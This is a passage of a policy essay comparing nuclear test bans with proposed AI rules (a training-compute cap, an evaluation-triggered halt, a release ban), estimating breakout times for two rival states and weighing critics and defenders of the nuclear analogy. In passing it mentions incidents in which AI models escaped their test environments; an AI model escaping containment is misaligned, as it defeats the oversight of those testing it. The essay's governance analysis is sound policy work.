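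Suppose that under the halt each state evaluates its successor after every tenth of the run, about every two weeks, and that the sixth checkpoint of A's model exceeds the agreed limit. A stops on day 87. It has the old model and an unfinished successor, which it can copy and which has already received six times as much computation as the old one. If no checkpoint exceeds the limit, A finishes on day 145 and the rule has not restricted its training. B may stop at a different point. If B has better training methods, its model will probably reach the limit with less computation, and the two states will end up with models of roughly equal skill on whatever the evaluation measures. A cap would instead allow both states the same computation, so B would keep the advantage of its better methods.

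Under the ban on release, each state finishes one successor on day 145 and another on day 289, and is halfway through a third when the year ends. The public still has only the old model. The companies have lost revenue and whatever they would have learned from customers, but their staff have spent months using the two new models, perhaps to help design the third.

| After one year | Cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Halt triggered by evaluations | Ban on release |
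|---|---|---|---|
| Models each state holds | The old one, perhaps improved in small runs | The old one and an unfinished successor | The old one, two finished successors and half of a third |
| Models the public can use | The old one | The old one, perhaps also a checkpoint below the limit | The old one |
| Training still needed for a model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 58 days | None |

The ban on release also does little to calm the rivalry, because A cannot see how many successors B has trained. Panda and McKeon point out that as the stakes rise, governments find it harder to dismiss the worst case. Here the worst case is that B has used every chip all year to train successors, so A has a reason to do the same.

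These outcomes make it harder to use nuclear test bans as a precedent for slowing AI. Of the three rules, the ban on release is closest to a test ban in what it still allows, and it would not directly slow development in either state. The cap would slow development, but by stopping the states from building models above the limit, whereas the test bans let them keep building warheads. If the evaluation is the test, a cap is like a rule against building any new type of warhead, which would leave nothing new to explode. If the release is the test, the cap applies even further ahead of it, well before a state decides whether to field a model. Advocates can still defend the cap on its merits, but it would restrict states more than the limits they accepted in 1974.

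### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is how long a party needs, after abandoning a rule, to obtain what the rule forbade. Under the ban on release, it is close to zero because the models already exist and a company can give customers access within days. A state that quit after a year would release two generations of models at once without warning.

A can break the cap in a little over seven hours, but it needs 145 days to get the successor it wants, provided that its data and code are ready and nothing goes wrong. The cap is a fiftieth of the compute used to train A's existing model, so a small violation gains very little. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, would take about three days and, with the same methods, would produce a worse model than the one A already uses. The two states could probably overlook an occasional small breach, as Washington and Moscow agreed to do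 with slight overruns of the 150-kiloton limit.

But leaving existing models in place also gives a cheater a head start, because A can continue to train the old model. Spending another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, as much as the old model's entire training used, would take A about two weeks. Nobody can predict how much the model would improve. The MIRI draft's lower ceiling for post-training, 10²³ FLOP, addresses this risk on paper, but 100,000 chips reach that ceiling in 42 minutes. The shortest breakout that matters may therefore be closer to two weeks than to five months.

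How much A gains also depends on how quickly B reacts. Suppose B discovers A's run after 30 days, takes 10 more to decide, and then starts the same run on its own 100,000 chips. B finishes 40 days after A. If they have equal chips and methods, A's lead equals B's delay in starting. This is a reason for continuous monitoring inside data centres, which would shorten the delay but not lengthen A's run.

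The length of the run depends only on the number of chips and the computation needed for the forbidden model. The table assumes that research on training methods continues under the cap and that the computation needed for the successor falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate the MIRI drafters cite.

| Chips held by the state | Breakout now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
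| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 161 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days |
| 200,000 | 72 days | 24 days | 8 days |

A cap that leaves chip stocks alone therefore gives a period of warning that shrinks over time. If A doubled its chips and the estimate held, its breakout time would fall from 145 days to 24 within a year, without any violation. Reducing the stock would lengthen breakout time. After two years, a state with 10,000 chips would need about as long as one with 100,000 needs now. This is the practical argument for combining a cap with limits on chips or on research into training methods, as the MIRI draft proposes. Both additions make the agreement even less like a test ban.

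### What the critics say

Some specialists think people should stop looking to nuclear history for models of AI governance. In a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both work on nuclear policy, argue that the comparison makes nuclear governance look more successful than it was and hides differences that will make AI harder to govern.

The essay's historical argument concerns the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees with the threat of losing military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. States that were determined enough and could withstand the pressure, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, built the bomb anyway. The essay similarly argues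 that luck played a large part in the 81 years without nuclear war, including during the Cuban missile crisis.

Proposals for a training cap depend less on that history than proposals for a non-proliferation treaty do, because the test bans provide a separate and better-measured record. But much of the restraint that Panda and LaRoche describe came from a strong state pressing a weaker one. In the example above, neither A nor B could pressure the other as Washington pressured Taipei, so a cap between equals would have to rest on mutual interest and good monitoring.

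The essay's other differences between AI and nuclear weapons affect a cap unevenly. The essay argues that governments can track nuclear material much better than the components of AI. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. This is a strong objection to a rule on finished models but a much weaker one to a rule on large clusters of chips, which nobody can copy. Private companies, not governments, develop most AI, which is a serious problem for a cap because A and B would each have to control companies that earn money by building larger models. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Current American laws would not let the government stop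 a large training run, so the United States has hardly begun that work.

They also doubt that the public will support strict controls, because the danger is still abstract. AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima, and they think the incidents in which models escaped their test environments are too ambiguous and too remote from most people's lives to create lasting pressure. The history of test bans offers some support for this, since governments took nine years to agree on the 1963 treaty even after fallout sickened the Lucky Dragon's crew.

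#### Whether release has a nuclear counterpart

Panda and LaRoche write in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that is "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative". This is the claim that bears most directly on the choice of a counterpart, and it reached many readers second-hand. Gibbons (2026) quotes it in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks, but attributes it only to two unnamed experts. Her link leads to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, at the same address Panda gives for it in his newsletter.

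The claim holds for published weights, because a developer who downloads them has the device itself and can improve it with further training. It is weaker for models that a company keeps on its own computers, because the company can withdraw access. Even for these models, nothing in nuclear history resembles millions of people using the same system from their homes.

The claim also weakens the comparison between release and a weapon's entry into service. When the B83 entered service, it went to the US Air Force, which kept it under guard. Gibbons cites the American standard of "surety", under which weapons must be "safe, secure, and under positive control", and contrasts it with AI companies' business model, which depends on spreading products quickly and widely. She also points out that most of the harm from a released model would come later, when some users put it to malicious use.

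Gibbons suggests delaying the public deployment of more capable models and placing strict limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. The two-state example suggests that the limits on self-improvement would have to provide most of the restraint, because companies that only delayed deployment could keep building and using more capable models internally.

If release has no nuclear counterpart, test bans can't show what a ban on release would do. A training cap has the same problem, because it allows release of the models it leaves in place. If B published the weights of its old model, A and everyone else could download them, and anyone with enough chips could train the model further. The draft treaty restricts that further training, but test bans provide no experience of enforcing such a rule on people who already have the weights.

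### What an imperfect analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the best general defence of such comparisons, and it appeared a year before the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, from the early years of the bomb to power plant regulation. She agrees with the critics about many differences, including that software is intangible, private companies dominate the field, and AI is a general-purpose technology. But she found that the analogy serves several purposes that "do not require the domains to be identical". Researchers can use it to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, to warn against approaches that failed, and to make bold proposals seem worth discussing. Only copying a policy directly from one field to the other requires close similarity.

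Her sample probably favoured the analogy. She included only works that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI, and she left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. A writer who had concluded that nuclear history was no use for AI would have had little reason to write a paper that qualified. The review therefore shows how people use the comparison when they think it worth making, but not how often it misleads them.

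Still, her point applies well to training caps. In the 1974 treaty, rival states accepted a numerical ceiling that both had recently exceeded. That makes a FLOP ceiling easier to take seriously, whether or not a run resembles an explosion. Breakout time also carries over easily, and so does deterrence, at least as a way of asking questions. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. In the two-state example, B might have up to 145 days to make such a threat if it noticed A's run, but practically no time if the run took seven hours.

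In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and rivals cannot be expected to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. If B in the example had 25,000 chips instead of 100,000, A could still break out of the cap in 145 days, but B would need 579. A seemingly even-handed cap, with one ceiling for everybody, would let A overtake B at will, so B would have good reason to refuse it.

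The reply fails when someone uses the test bans to predict what a cap would do. One such argument is that a cap asks little of states because the test bans asked little. That follows only if a training run is to a model what an explosion is to a warhead, but a training run makes the model. Another argument is that a cap would slow AI as the moratorium slowed new warheads. The moratorium worked by leaving designers unsure of weapons they could still have built, whereas a cap would leave developers without the model. A cap would probably have a stronger effect at first, and it would then weaken faster as training methods improved. A third argument is that inspectors could verify a cap as seismologists verify the test bans. Hatz reports a warning from Sastry and colleagues that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. All three arguments assume that a policy's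 effects in one field will carry over to the other, which by Hatz's own account requires close similarity.

The 1963 treaty drove tests underground, and the lesson for AI depends on which stage corresponds to a test. If it is the training run, the lesson is to watch for runs that developers split up or hide on small clusters. If it is the release, the lesson is to watch for models that companies use for months without showing them to anyone outside. Inspectors who prepared only for hidden training runs would be counting FLOP while the two successors in the example were already in use.
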